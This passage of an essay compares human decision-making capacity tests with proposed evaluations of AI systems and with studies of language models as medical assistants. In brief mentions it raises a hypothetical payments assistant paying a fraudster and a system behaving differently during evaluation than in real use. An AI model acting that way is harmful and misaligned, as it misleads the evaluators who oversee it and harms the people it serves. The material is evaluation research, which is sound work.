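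They object to the explanation because capacity is supposed to track whether a choice is autonomous, meaning that it comes from the person's own beliefs and values. The danger to Hansel does not make his choice less autonomous than Gretel's. If the doctors overrule him, they are putting his welfare above his autonomy, and the finding of incapacity conceals this. The finding also cannot justify overruling him, because the assessor had to balance his welfare against his autonomy to reach it.

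Using one threshold for every level of risk wouldn't solve the problem, because a low threshold would let Hansel refuse and a high one would stop Gretel. If Hansel's choice isn't autonomous enough to deserve respect, neither is Gretel's. Fogal and Schwan would therefore abandon the single notion and use a separate measure of autonomy, which doctors would consider alongside the patient's welfare when deciding who has the final say. They are writing about medical ethics and do not propose a replacement for the legal test.

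The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an analogy to help explain why clinicians vary the threshold. A cooking student makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her odds are the same whether she is making breakfast or taking the entrance exam for chef school, but it might be fair to demand better odds when failure would have worse consequences. This is a good argument for caution, but it also supports Fogal and Schwan's main point, because the higher threshold protects the person without measuring any change in her ability. Kane's framework for test scores similarly separates what a score shows from what someone should do about it. A doctor could still give the yes-or-no verdict that the law needs while recording the patient's abilities and the risks separately.

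### The frontal lobe paradox

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes can explain a sensible course of action in an interview and then fail to follow it in daily life. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox, or the "knowing-doing dissociation". *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case, an accountant known as EVR who lost part of both frontal lobes in surgery. He still had an IQ above 130 and scored well on tests of executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan and control what they do. But he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

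The proposed explanation is that the interview supplies the structure that these patients lack. Tasks in a consulting room have clear rules, and the assessor chooses the subject, asks one question at a time and can return to a point that the patient has missed. At home, patients have to notice for themselves that something needs deciding, remember the relevant facts, get started and keep going despite interruptions. Their fluent speech can hide the difficulty, because damage to the frontal lobes often leaves language and verbal reasoning intact.

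The legal duty to help people decide may widen the difference. An assessor must take all practicable steps to support a person before finding that he lacks capacity. This is fair, but it can mean that he performs much better in the interview than he will on his own. The difference matters less for consent to an operation, because the surgeon carries out the decision, but someone who decides to live alone has to act on that decision every day, through many smaller choices about food, money and medicine.

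To find how much research supported the paradox, Newstead and colleagues searched for its names and for related terms such as "dysexecutive syndrome". They screened 20,537 results and found only 28 relevant documents. Of these, 26 described a discrepancy between test results and everyday life, but only ten used one of the paradox's names, according to the review's table. Five of the ten were news articles, one was a briefing pack for members of the British parliament, two were position articles, and two were books or chapters.

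Six of the seven clinical case studies dated from before 2000, and none used the paradox's name. Nine journal articles had appeared since 2000, but four were position articles, which tended to cite earlier position articles. Much of the recent public discussion went back to a single 2018 article by Melanie George and Sam Gilbert, which was the only source the parliamentary briefing pack cited on the subject.

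Newstead and colleagues accept that ordinary tests can miss the effects of frontal lobe damage, and their review does not refute the paradox. They may have missed relevant studies, because one person did most of the screening and the databases yielded only six of the 28 documents, while 11 came from following up references. More research on the same problem could well exist under other names. But the evidence they found consists largely of striking individual cases, which show that a good interview can mislead but are far too few to show how often this happens.

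Studies differ on how well ordinary tests predict people's capacity to decide. *Shades of grey*, a paper on alcohol-related brain damage, reports that problems with memory and executive function predicted impaired decision-making in people with traumatic brain injuries. An earlier study of such patients by Dreer and colleagues found only a weak correlation between measures of executive impairment and a legal standard of appreciation. A low score may therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't settle whether someone can make a particular decision.

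### Interview or observation

Some British guidance responds to the paradox by advising assessors to gather evidence from outside the interview. *Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) recommends observing whether people follow through on what they said they would do. It calls for a "3D" assessment, which combines observation with conversations with the person and with those around them. The *Executive Capacity 7 Minute Briefing* from Enfield Council, a London local authority, also describes evidence from outside the interview as essential. It refers readers to George and Gilbert's article, so the advice and the public discussion draw partly on the same source.

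The advice is sensible even though the research behind it is limited, but observation can mislead assessors because many people with healthy brains say they will cook more and then order a takeaway. An assessor who treats every broken resolution as a sign of incapacity is using the outcome approach again. Assessors who follow the 2025 guidance partly avoid this by looking for repeated mismatches between what people say and what they do, in people who also cannot explain why they changed course. Even then, the mismatches are only a reason to doubt capacity, and the assessor still has to work out whether the person can use the relevant information when making the decision in question.

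Other researchers think a better interview can find the problem. *Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change* (Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of six men aged 25 to 80, all with histories of poor decisions after brain injuries. A psychiatrist interviewed each man twice, for one to two hours each time, about his care and taking part in the study. The researchers also used clinical records and information from other people.

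No single test of executive function picked out all six. One man scored "very superior" on a test of spotting patterns and "impaired" on a test of completing sentences. Several of the six could describe their own problems with surprising insight. The man with the mixed results knew that he lost his temper quickly and found it hard to stick to decisions. He remembered begging every day to leave hospital because he felt fine, then discovering at home that he couldn't manage the stairs. Yet when discussing where he should live next, he wanted a fresh start without anyone's help.

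Owen and colleagues distinguish awareness of a past problem from awareness at the time of a decision. Even a person who is aware of a problem while deciding may not use that awareness to decide, in which case they say it is not "online". Another man agreed that he now lost his temper easily, but knowing this did not stop him from threatening, moments later, to go out and punch another patient who had made a noise.

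They conclude that assessors can detect this failure in an interview if they ask about a decision the person currently faces as well as past ones. They suggest checking whether the person uses what he knows about his own difficulties, whether he can pause an impulse long enough to consider it, and whether his emotional reactions fit his stated values. The first man might sound well informed in a conversation about what went wrong last year, but when asked to plan his next home, he left out the help he would need.

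The study had no comparison group and included only six men, who had been injured between one and 19 years earlier. The researchers already knew that all six had made poor decisions. The study therefore shows that the failure can appear in an interview, which some clinicians had doubted, but it does not show how many patients would pass the same interview and still fail at home. To allow for this possibility, Owen and colleagues recommend speaking to people who know the patient, both before and after the interview. Where doubt remains, they recommend another interview, more evidence from others or a trial of supported decision-making.

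An interview is therefore good evidence of what someone can understand and weigh with that much help. For consent to surgery, this may be nearly all an assessor needs to know. The interview is weaker evidence of whether the person can carry out a plan alone for months. Repeating it helps if the person's condition varies from day to day. *Shades of grey* reports the views of psychiatrists who recommend repeat assessments for people with alcohol-related brain damage. But if the first interview went well because the assessor kept the person on track, a second one in the same style will probably go well for the same reason.

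Suppose a man with a frontal lobe injury wants to leave hospital and promises to cook for himself. A trial week at home would show whether he does, and a conversation afterwards would help explain what happened. If he says he got bored with cooking and lived on sandwiches, he may simply have changed his mind. If he insists he cooked every night but a week's groceries have gone bad in the fridge, the assessor has a much better reason to doubt that he can weigh the risks of living alone.

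## Functional tests proposed for AI systems

No published work appears to put an AI system through all four parts of the legal test of capacity. Some papers come close but address different questions. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) uses Grisso and Appelbaum's four abilities to study how machine-learning tools affect the autonomy of the people who use them. *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence* considers AI as an aid to experts who judge whether someone can make a will. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) proposes assessing AI systems, partly on whether they can foresee consequences and combine information for a decision, but it does so to determine what protection a possibly conscious system should have in experiments, not whether anyone should rely on the system's decisions.

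In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, the philosopher Bonard (2024) suggests naming the mental capacities that an activity requires, finding the experiments that detect them in people, and adapting those experiments for AI. He applies this method to communication. More recent proposals deal with decisions, but none covers everything that the legal test does.

### A test of intention-like behaviour

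Courts can't observe what a defendant intended, so they infer it from what he did. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) apply the same approach to AI with the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT), proposed in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They use "intentionality" to mean a pattern of behaviour, not consciousness or legal personhood. They worry that an AI system may cause harm through a long chain of actions that nobody specified, leaving courts unable to find a person with the state of mind that liability requires.

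FIT has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 4:

- **Purpose (P):** the system works towards a stable objective.
- **Foresight (F):** it anticipates the later consequences of its actions.
- **Volition (V):** it starts tasks that nobody prompted it to start.
- **Temporal commitment (T):** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence (C):** its steps and explanations fit together and serve the objective.

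The overall score is the average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6.

The accompanying protocol, FIT-Eval, elicits the behaviour with invented planning problems, tasks that require several steps and tools, and stress tests that disrupt a task in progress. These are templates, and evaluators must write the actual tasks for the setting where they plan to use the system. They then score each dimension and average the scores. Chiappetta and Mahari leave the detailed procedures for human raters to future work.

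A high score on the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) is a reason for more supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little oversight, and give it a score of about 3.0, or level 3. At that level, they suggest, a lawyer should approve key clauses and the system should have less freedom to change terms by itself. *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, the project's web page at Stanford Law School, adds that a score could trigger liability for the people and institutions behind the system. In capacity law, by contrast, a patient who does well on a capacity test keeps the right to decide.

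In FIT-Eval, the evaluator fixes much of the context of use, including the goal, the tools and the setting, when writing the task. The interruptions then test whether the system can carry its plan through them. No dimension covers whether the plan was worth continuing, whether the user had the authority to ask for it, or whether the rules allowed it. A payments assistant that chases a missing invoice, tries again after an error and then pays a fraudster could score well on the dimensions of purpose, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. FIT measures intention-like behaviour rather than good judgement, and Chiappetta and Mahari don't claim otherwise.

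The average can also hide the most worrying systems. A system with 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, and so does one with 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. Both are at level 3, but the first pursues its goals persistently without anticipating what might go wrong. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending different restrictions for different profiles, such as shorter tasks for a persistent system with little foresight. But they also suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans, which would lower its score while making it worse at anticipating harm.

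The paper proposing FIT describes it as not yet validated and reports no scores from real systems. The thresholds are provisional, and a system might behave differently during the evaluation than in use.

### Reading the facts and acting on them

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) comes closer to the legal distinction between understanding information and using it. It mainly tests "System One" models, which choose an AI agent's next action from a list of options without writing any text. These models are fast and cheap, but when one chooses badly, there is no written reasoning to show whether it misread the situation or read it correctly and still chose the wrong action.

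Each test item is a snapshot of a task in progress, containing the goal, what the agent has done and seen so far, any rules, and every action it could take next. One question is what to do next. Others are about facts, such as whether the last action worked, what the agent is carrying, or whether the rules permit a certain action. The model gets the same snapshot for every question but answers each one separately, so its answer to one can't help it with another.

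The 19,663 snapshots came from simulated household chores and text games, airline and retail customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems, of which 14 were System One models and three were ordinary open language models with their reasoning switched off, and compared them with GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. The table gives the results, as percentages of all snapshots, for the most accurate fast system (Gemma-4-31B), a commercial System One model (JEV), a weaker open one (Kev-9B) and GPT-6.1.

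| System | All facts right, action right | All facts right, action wrong | Some fact wrong, action right | Some fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 |

For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came on snapshots where the model had answered every factual question correctly. A high share is expected when a model rarely gets the facts wrong. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right on 94% of snapshots, so most of its errors were likely to fall there whatever caused them. It chose the wrong action about 10% of the time when it had the facts right and about 30% of the time when it didn't, so correct reading clearly helped. But even with every fact right, the six systems chose wrongly on 10–21% of snapshots.

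When one of these systems got a fact wrong, it still chose the right action 62–70% of the time, so a correct decision is weak evidence that a system has understood the case.

Some of the actions scored as wrong were as good as the official answer. Li and colleagues replayed the errors in three simulators to measure how much worse each one made the outcome. Of the errors that GPT-6.1 made after reading every fact correctly, 34% were equally good choices in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the user when the official answer was to act, typically by making a change the user had just confirmed. This counts as a mistake, but an accounts department might want an assistant that checks once more before it sends money.

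A model might also answer every factual question correctly and still miss a fact the questions didn't cover. To rule this out, Li and colleagues built 1,200 snapshots in which the answers to the factual questions determine the right action. Each snapshot has four rules in order, and the model must follow the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does.

JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. When it received only a list of the facts, it chose the right action every time. When it had to both find the facts in the agent's history and apply the rules, its accuracy fell to 79%. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97%, and a simple program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%. JEV could do each step separately but often failed when it had to do both at once. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped the correct rule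 and applied a later one whose condition also held. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

Not every system had this problem. Gemma scored 99% from the full history. GPT-6.1 scored 93%, but in 60 of its 86 errors it had misread at least one relevant fact. The cleanest part of the experiment therefore suggests that the reasoning model mainly had trouble reading the facts rather than using them.

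Li and colleagues' customer service result is the most relevant to the payments assistant. They edited one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action, much as a fraud flag would. JEV, Gemma and two other systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but across 83 matched cases they changed their action only 22–57% of the time, depending on the system. A test that asked only what the records contained would not have detected these failures. Eikos-27B changed its action most often, 72% of the time.

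This looks a little like the frontal lobe paradox, because narrow questions seem to provide structure that the model lacks when it has to decide. The resemblance is only in behaviour, and Li and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models. They tested single decisions from recorded histories, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would correct its mistake a step later.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different kind of task. Fifteen models responded to 400 everyday scenarios about human rights. All 15 scored lower on reasoning about what the situation permitted than on comprehending it, by 24% on average but only 5% for GPT-6.1. The two abilities have separate rating scales, so part of the gap may be due to high marks being harder to get on the reasoning scale.

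### Decisions that have to change

Testing a system at a single moment can't show whether it changes its decisions for good reasons. Suppose the payments assistant has refused to release a payment because of a fraud flag. It should reconsider if the fraud team clears the flag, but not if the member of staff just asks again more angrily. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes testing both responses over a sequence of changing circumstances.

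His worked example concerns a research file with records of individual participants. The rules allow only combined figures to be published, and needless delay does harm. At first the system should withhold the file and suggest releasing combined figures. Once someone has checked those figures, it should allow their release. The sponsor then demands the original file, which should not change either decision. An audit finds that the combined figures could reveal individual records, so the system should pause the release. If someone then repeats the request more confidently, the system should maintain the pause. Once a review approves corrected figures, it should allow their release.

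The sequence contains three changes that matter and two attempts at pressure. Piran measures how often the system responds adequately after a change that matters, and how often it maintains an adequate response under pressure. A system that always withholds everything responds adequately after only one of the three changes, the audit. Its response is adequate before only one of the two attempts at pressure, and it maintains that response. Its rates are therefore 33% and 100%. Piran uses the lower rate rather than the average of 67%, because firmness shouldn't make up for a failure to respond to new facts. A system that always releases the original file gets 0% on the first measure and no score on the second, because he gives no credit for maintaining an inadequate response.

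A panel that includes specialists and representatives of the people affected decides in advance which responses are adequate. More than one response can be adequate. Where reasonable people disagree about values, the system gets a separate score under each view. Raters also judge seven aspects of each response, including whether it fits the actual deadline and respects the limits of the system's authority. The overall score is the lowest of the nine components.

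So far the evidence consists of simulations and a small pilot. One simulation tested whether the method could identify a system's weakest component when another was almost as weak. With 24 scenarios in each subject area, the method picked the right one only 64% of the time. In the pilot, doctors and AI researchers rated advice from six chatbot set-ups on five medical emergencies, producing 71 evaluation records. Ratings were lowest for attention to long-term consequences, at an average of 2.70 out of 4. But the pilot used an earlier scoring scheme with no agreed standard for an adequate response, so Piran could not calculate the two rates from it. He uses the pilot only to illustrate how weaknesses disappear in averages.

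The full study would be expensive, with up to 1.24 million ratings. It is still unknown whether the scores would predict good decisions better than ordinary capability tests do, and Piran states that "no score here authorizes deployment". The design also leaves out an important part of context, the effect of the system's decisions on later events, because the system only gives advice and later events follow a script whatever it recommends. In an office, by contrast, a payment released by mistake on Monday would change what the assistant could do on Tuesday.

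### Where the comparison with people fails

Tests of human capacity can be short because assessors assume much that they don't test. A patient who can explain what an amputation involves will almost certainly recognise the same operation when another doctor describes it differently. This is much less certain with a language model. van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. They also cite a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

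A model's abilities can also be uneven in ways that are hard to predict. On 600 new snapshots from a text game, Li and colleagues found that JEV and Gemma both answered every factual question correctly. JEV then chose the right action 95% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemma, although Gemma was the better system overall.

For the same reason, failing a human test may mean something different for a machine. In 2024, researchers gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for cognitive impairment. Several scored below the usual cut-off, according to *DiAbot*, a paper on dementia screening. BMJ Group (2024) reported that all of them failed tasks involving visual abstraction and executive function. A low score in a person is a reason to look for a wider decline, but in a chatbot it may show only that the chatbot was bad at those tasks.

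Appreciation, one of the four abilities, is especially hard to test in AI systems. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of tests used with patients, says that some measure appreciation by whether people acknowledge their own illness and the possible treatments. A payments assistant has no illness and no money to lose. The nearest equivalent would be recognising that a general rule applies to the payment it is handling. Patients are allowed to make choices that others consider foolish, but an assistant makes decisions on the company's behalf, so the company has good reason to judge it by the results.

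The two kinds of test also have different purposes. The law protects people's right to decide and presumes they have capacity. A test of an AI assistant is supposed to justify delegating decisions to it, so the burden of proof should be reversed. A company doesn't wrong its software by refusing to let it release payments, and the company can set the pass mark as high as the possible losses warrant.

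The legal test limits each finding to one decision at one time, and that limit is still well worth copying. An assistant that has passed a test of matching invoices would therefore need a separate test for flagged accounts, and another after a software update. Unlike the doctor, the company can also put the same case to the assistant a thousand times, with and without the flag.

### When a human standard hides competence

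Testers who hold AI to a human standard can also miss competence it has. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss this as "anthropocentric bias", a term from the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf. It covers dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, and holding machines to standards that people wouldn't meet either. Some comparisons are unfair because the human participants get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

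Li and colleagues, for example, showed each system 644 snapshots of household tasks and asked it to name the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink. GPT-6.1 gave the official answer only 35% of the time, but chose the right action 95% of the time. Clef-27B, a System One model, was the best at naming the sub-goal, at 89%, but chose the right action only 81% of the time. A tester who required the human-style intermediate step would have preferred Clef-27B, even though it chose the right action less often than GPT-6.1.

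Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that requiring genuine moral understanding would exclude systems that reliably act as a good person would. He proposes ten criteria for assessing moral decisions, which focus on behaviour and include sensitivity to context. He admits that many of these qualities are hard to measure in open-ended real situations.

The objection is right about how a system reaches its decisions, but it doesn't lower the standard for the decisions themselves. The company could reasonably use an assistant that can't explain its decisions as a clerk would, but it would still need to see the assistant handle many flagged accounts correctly.

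## Medical questions answered alone and with real users

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have given the same cases to language models alone and to people using those models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read short scenarios that described symptoms as if the participant had them. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

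Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from that list.

Bean and colleagues assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each got a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now at least two years old and well behind current ones.

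When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbot groups did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

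The 95% figure is for naming illnesses, but a patient at home mainly has to decide whether and where to seek care. The right decision can depend on a single fact. A headache may call for rest or for an ambulance, depending on how suddenly it began. Given all the facts, the models made the right decision only 56% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their skill at naming illnesses was therefore a poor guide to how well they chose care, even without users involved.

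The marking rule may also exaggerate the gap on conditions, because an answer that lists more conditions is more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average. This problem doesn't affect the results for level of care, where the gap was much smaller, at about 12 points. For Llama 3, that gap was not statistically significant.

### Where the right answers got lost

In the transcripts of conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases, compared with 91–99% when given the full scenario. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

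To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

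Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In users' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

A competent system has to cope with patients who leave out symptoms, because they are part of real use, even if the omissions are the patients' fault and would hamper any adviser. Users with medical training have difficulty too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% on written cases and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

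Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, from which they selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

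The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, getting the level of care right 57% of the time and conditions right 61% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

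When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming relevant conditions, there was no sign of a relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a modest link could still exist. But a developer who relied on simulated patients would have expected nearly twice as many people to name a relevant condition as actually did.

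### How much of the gap a better test could close

A benchmark designer could fix some of these problems, for instance by using patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much of the fall from 95% to 34% such changes could explain.

They divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the questions and whether the model gets one message or several. Researchers can test these by comparing the benchmark's questions and answers with those from real use. Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the model answers, such as whether the patient follows the advice. Testing these requires data on people's decisions or their health, which collections of conversations don't contain.

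If R_B is a model's accuracy on the benchmark and R_D its accuracy in use, the gap is the sum of the contributions of the assumptions that fail:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Here Γ_a is the change in accuracy when the analyst drops assumption a. Raman and colleagues dropped the assumptions one at a time, using the data from the experiment with the public:

| Conditions of the test | Relevant condition named | Change |
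|---|---|---|
| Full case in doctors' wording | 95% | |
| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | −12 points |
| Patients' own wording, several turns | 64% | −19 points |
| Real users give the final answer | 34% | −30 points |

The first two changes concern task assumptions and together account for 31 points. The last concerns outcome assumptions and accounts for 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half the gap and that closing the rest requires studies of real users.

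How much of the drop in accuracy each change accounts for depends on which change is made first. Suppose the analyst had introduced several turns of conversation first, keeping the doctors' wording, and accuracy had fallen to 80%. The turns would then account for 15 points and the patients' wording for 16, instead of 19 and 12. The total would still be 31 points, because either order starts at 95% and ends at 64%.

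The half-and-half split also depends on the order of the steps, because the analysis left users' decisions until last. In that step, accuracy fell from 64% to 34%, so users kept about 53% of the correct suggestions. If users had instead seen the models' answers to the full case and kept the same share, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50%. Users' decisions would then account for 45 points of the gap, and the wording and turns together for only 16. Raman and colleagues call their method a heuristic for deciding which assumptions to test first, and it should be used only for that.

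Regardless of the order, a benchmark with realistic wording and conversations would have given these models about 64%. That is much closer to real use than 95%, but still 30 points above the 34% that users achieved. Even the 34% comes from paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. People who are really ill may describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened.

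### BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark should come with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that states its assumptions. The designer fills in the card once. Anyone thinking of using a model then goes through the same questions for their own setting. For the experiment with the public, the two sets of answers look roughly like this:

| Question | The benchmark | A patient using a chatbot |
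|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions? | Experienced doctors | The patient |
| Do they contain everything needed? | Yes | The patient may leave things out |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What does the score measure? | How often the model is right | It should measure what patients do |

After comparing the answers, the practitioner collects some real conversations and measures how far accuracy falls. If the fall is large, the developer improves the model and tests it again. Once the fall is small enough, the practitioner decides which assumptions about outcomes matter most and tests those with real users, in a randomised trial if necessary. Making an assumption true is sometimes easier than testing it. For example, if patients forget to follow good advice, a reminder may bring their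 decisions closer to the model's.

Raman and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by saying that testing the task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use. That is true for gaps as large as the ones they found. A score of 64% from 50 conversations has a margin of error of about 13 points in each direction, so a sample of that size can reveal a 31-point fall but can't show that a product is safe. They also argue that better models won't make this testing unnecessary, because a high-stakes use needs a realistic evaluation however capable the model is.

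Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions. A hospital can learn from a card that its patients will not write like doctors, but not how much accuracy will drop as a result, and the sizes of the drops in their example come from a single experiment. The cards are still worth having because they cost little to produce, and because a buyer who reads "one message, written by doctors" at least knows what to ask next.

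### When health workers get the advice

Health workers should be better than the public at describing a case and at spotting bad advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. At each visit, a community health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor saw the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Most studies of this kind rely on experts who read the notes afterwards and cannot know what the notes left out.

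After seeing the advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors saw little difference between the original and revised plans. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after revision, which could easily be chance. The share of plans with missing medicines fell by 2.5 points from 38%. The number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

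Laboratory results were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the model's advice, health workers avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. But they also added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one was positive (about 4%, compared with 11% in the researchers' broad screening). They also dropped one malaria test that would have been positive. The model had advised confirming a positive result before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

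This is partly because much of the advice would have moved the plans away from the doctor's. The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Their review therefore did little to separate good advice from bad. These figures are approximate because Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the recommendations, and the doctor's plan was not always right.

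Missing information explains only some of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's notes on the patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

Academic doctors who only read the notes saw a much larger improvement. They reviewed 59 cases, which the researchers had chosen because the clinic doctor had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the versions. The academic doctors found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. For the same patients, the clinic doctors found errors only 4 percentage points less often, which was not statistically significant.

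The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers understood the long-term risks better or the clinic doctors knew that a particular patient would not keep taking the pills. Either way, a test marked by experts reading notes would have recorded an improvement that the doctors who met the patients mostly did not see.

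Laboratory work requires physical skill as well as good advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with access to the models completed the tasks and five without it did. The trial found no benefit, but with so few successes it could have missed a modest one.

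### What a licensing exam takes for granted

A licensing exam is only part of the evidence about a doctor's ability. Developers often cite these exams as evidence of a model's medical ability, and it seems fair to hold a model to the same exam as a doctor, but doctors have also trained under supervision. The physicians at the Nigerian clinics, for example, had completed at least a four-year medical degree and an internship. During that time, supervisors can watch a trainee question patients, examine them, and decide when to ask for help.

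A written medical exam can leave out skills such as questioning a patient because the candidates' training has already covered them. Suppose supervisors have made sure that 95% of candidates can question a patient properly. Examiners can then be fairly confident that a candidate who passes the exam can do this, even though none of the questions tested it. A model with the same mark has not had this supervised training, so its mark is evidence only about the kind of question on the exam.

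Examiners also don't test skills that every candidate obviously has, such as telling whether a laboratory result is below, within or above the normal range shown next to it. Meta's Llama 2 had matched ChatGPT on licensing exams, but *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 Chat, a version of that model, correctly classified only about 27% of the low results and 50% of the high ones.

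The main experiment used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions. In one version, the models received all the examination and test results at once, as they would in an exam question. In the other, they started with the patient's account and had to ask for each result. Across three models, accuracy fell from 59–68% in the first version to 46–55% in the second. In a separate comparison on 80 of the patients, doctors scored 16–25 points higher than the models when all the information was supplied.

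These figures are out of date. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and data-protection rules stopped Hager and colleagues from testing GPT-4 at the time. Current models would probably do far better on all of these tests. The design is still useful because testing a model on the same patients with and without the facts supplied separates its medical knowledge from its ability to find the information it needs.

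A hospital can still reasonably use exam scores to rule models out, because a model that fails the exam probably lacks knowledge it needs. Before approving a model that passes, the hospital would need something closer to a doctor's training, with the model working on real cases while qualified people check the results.

### Trials with better results

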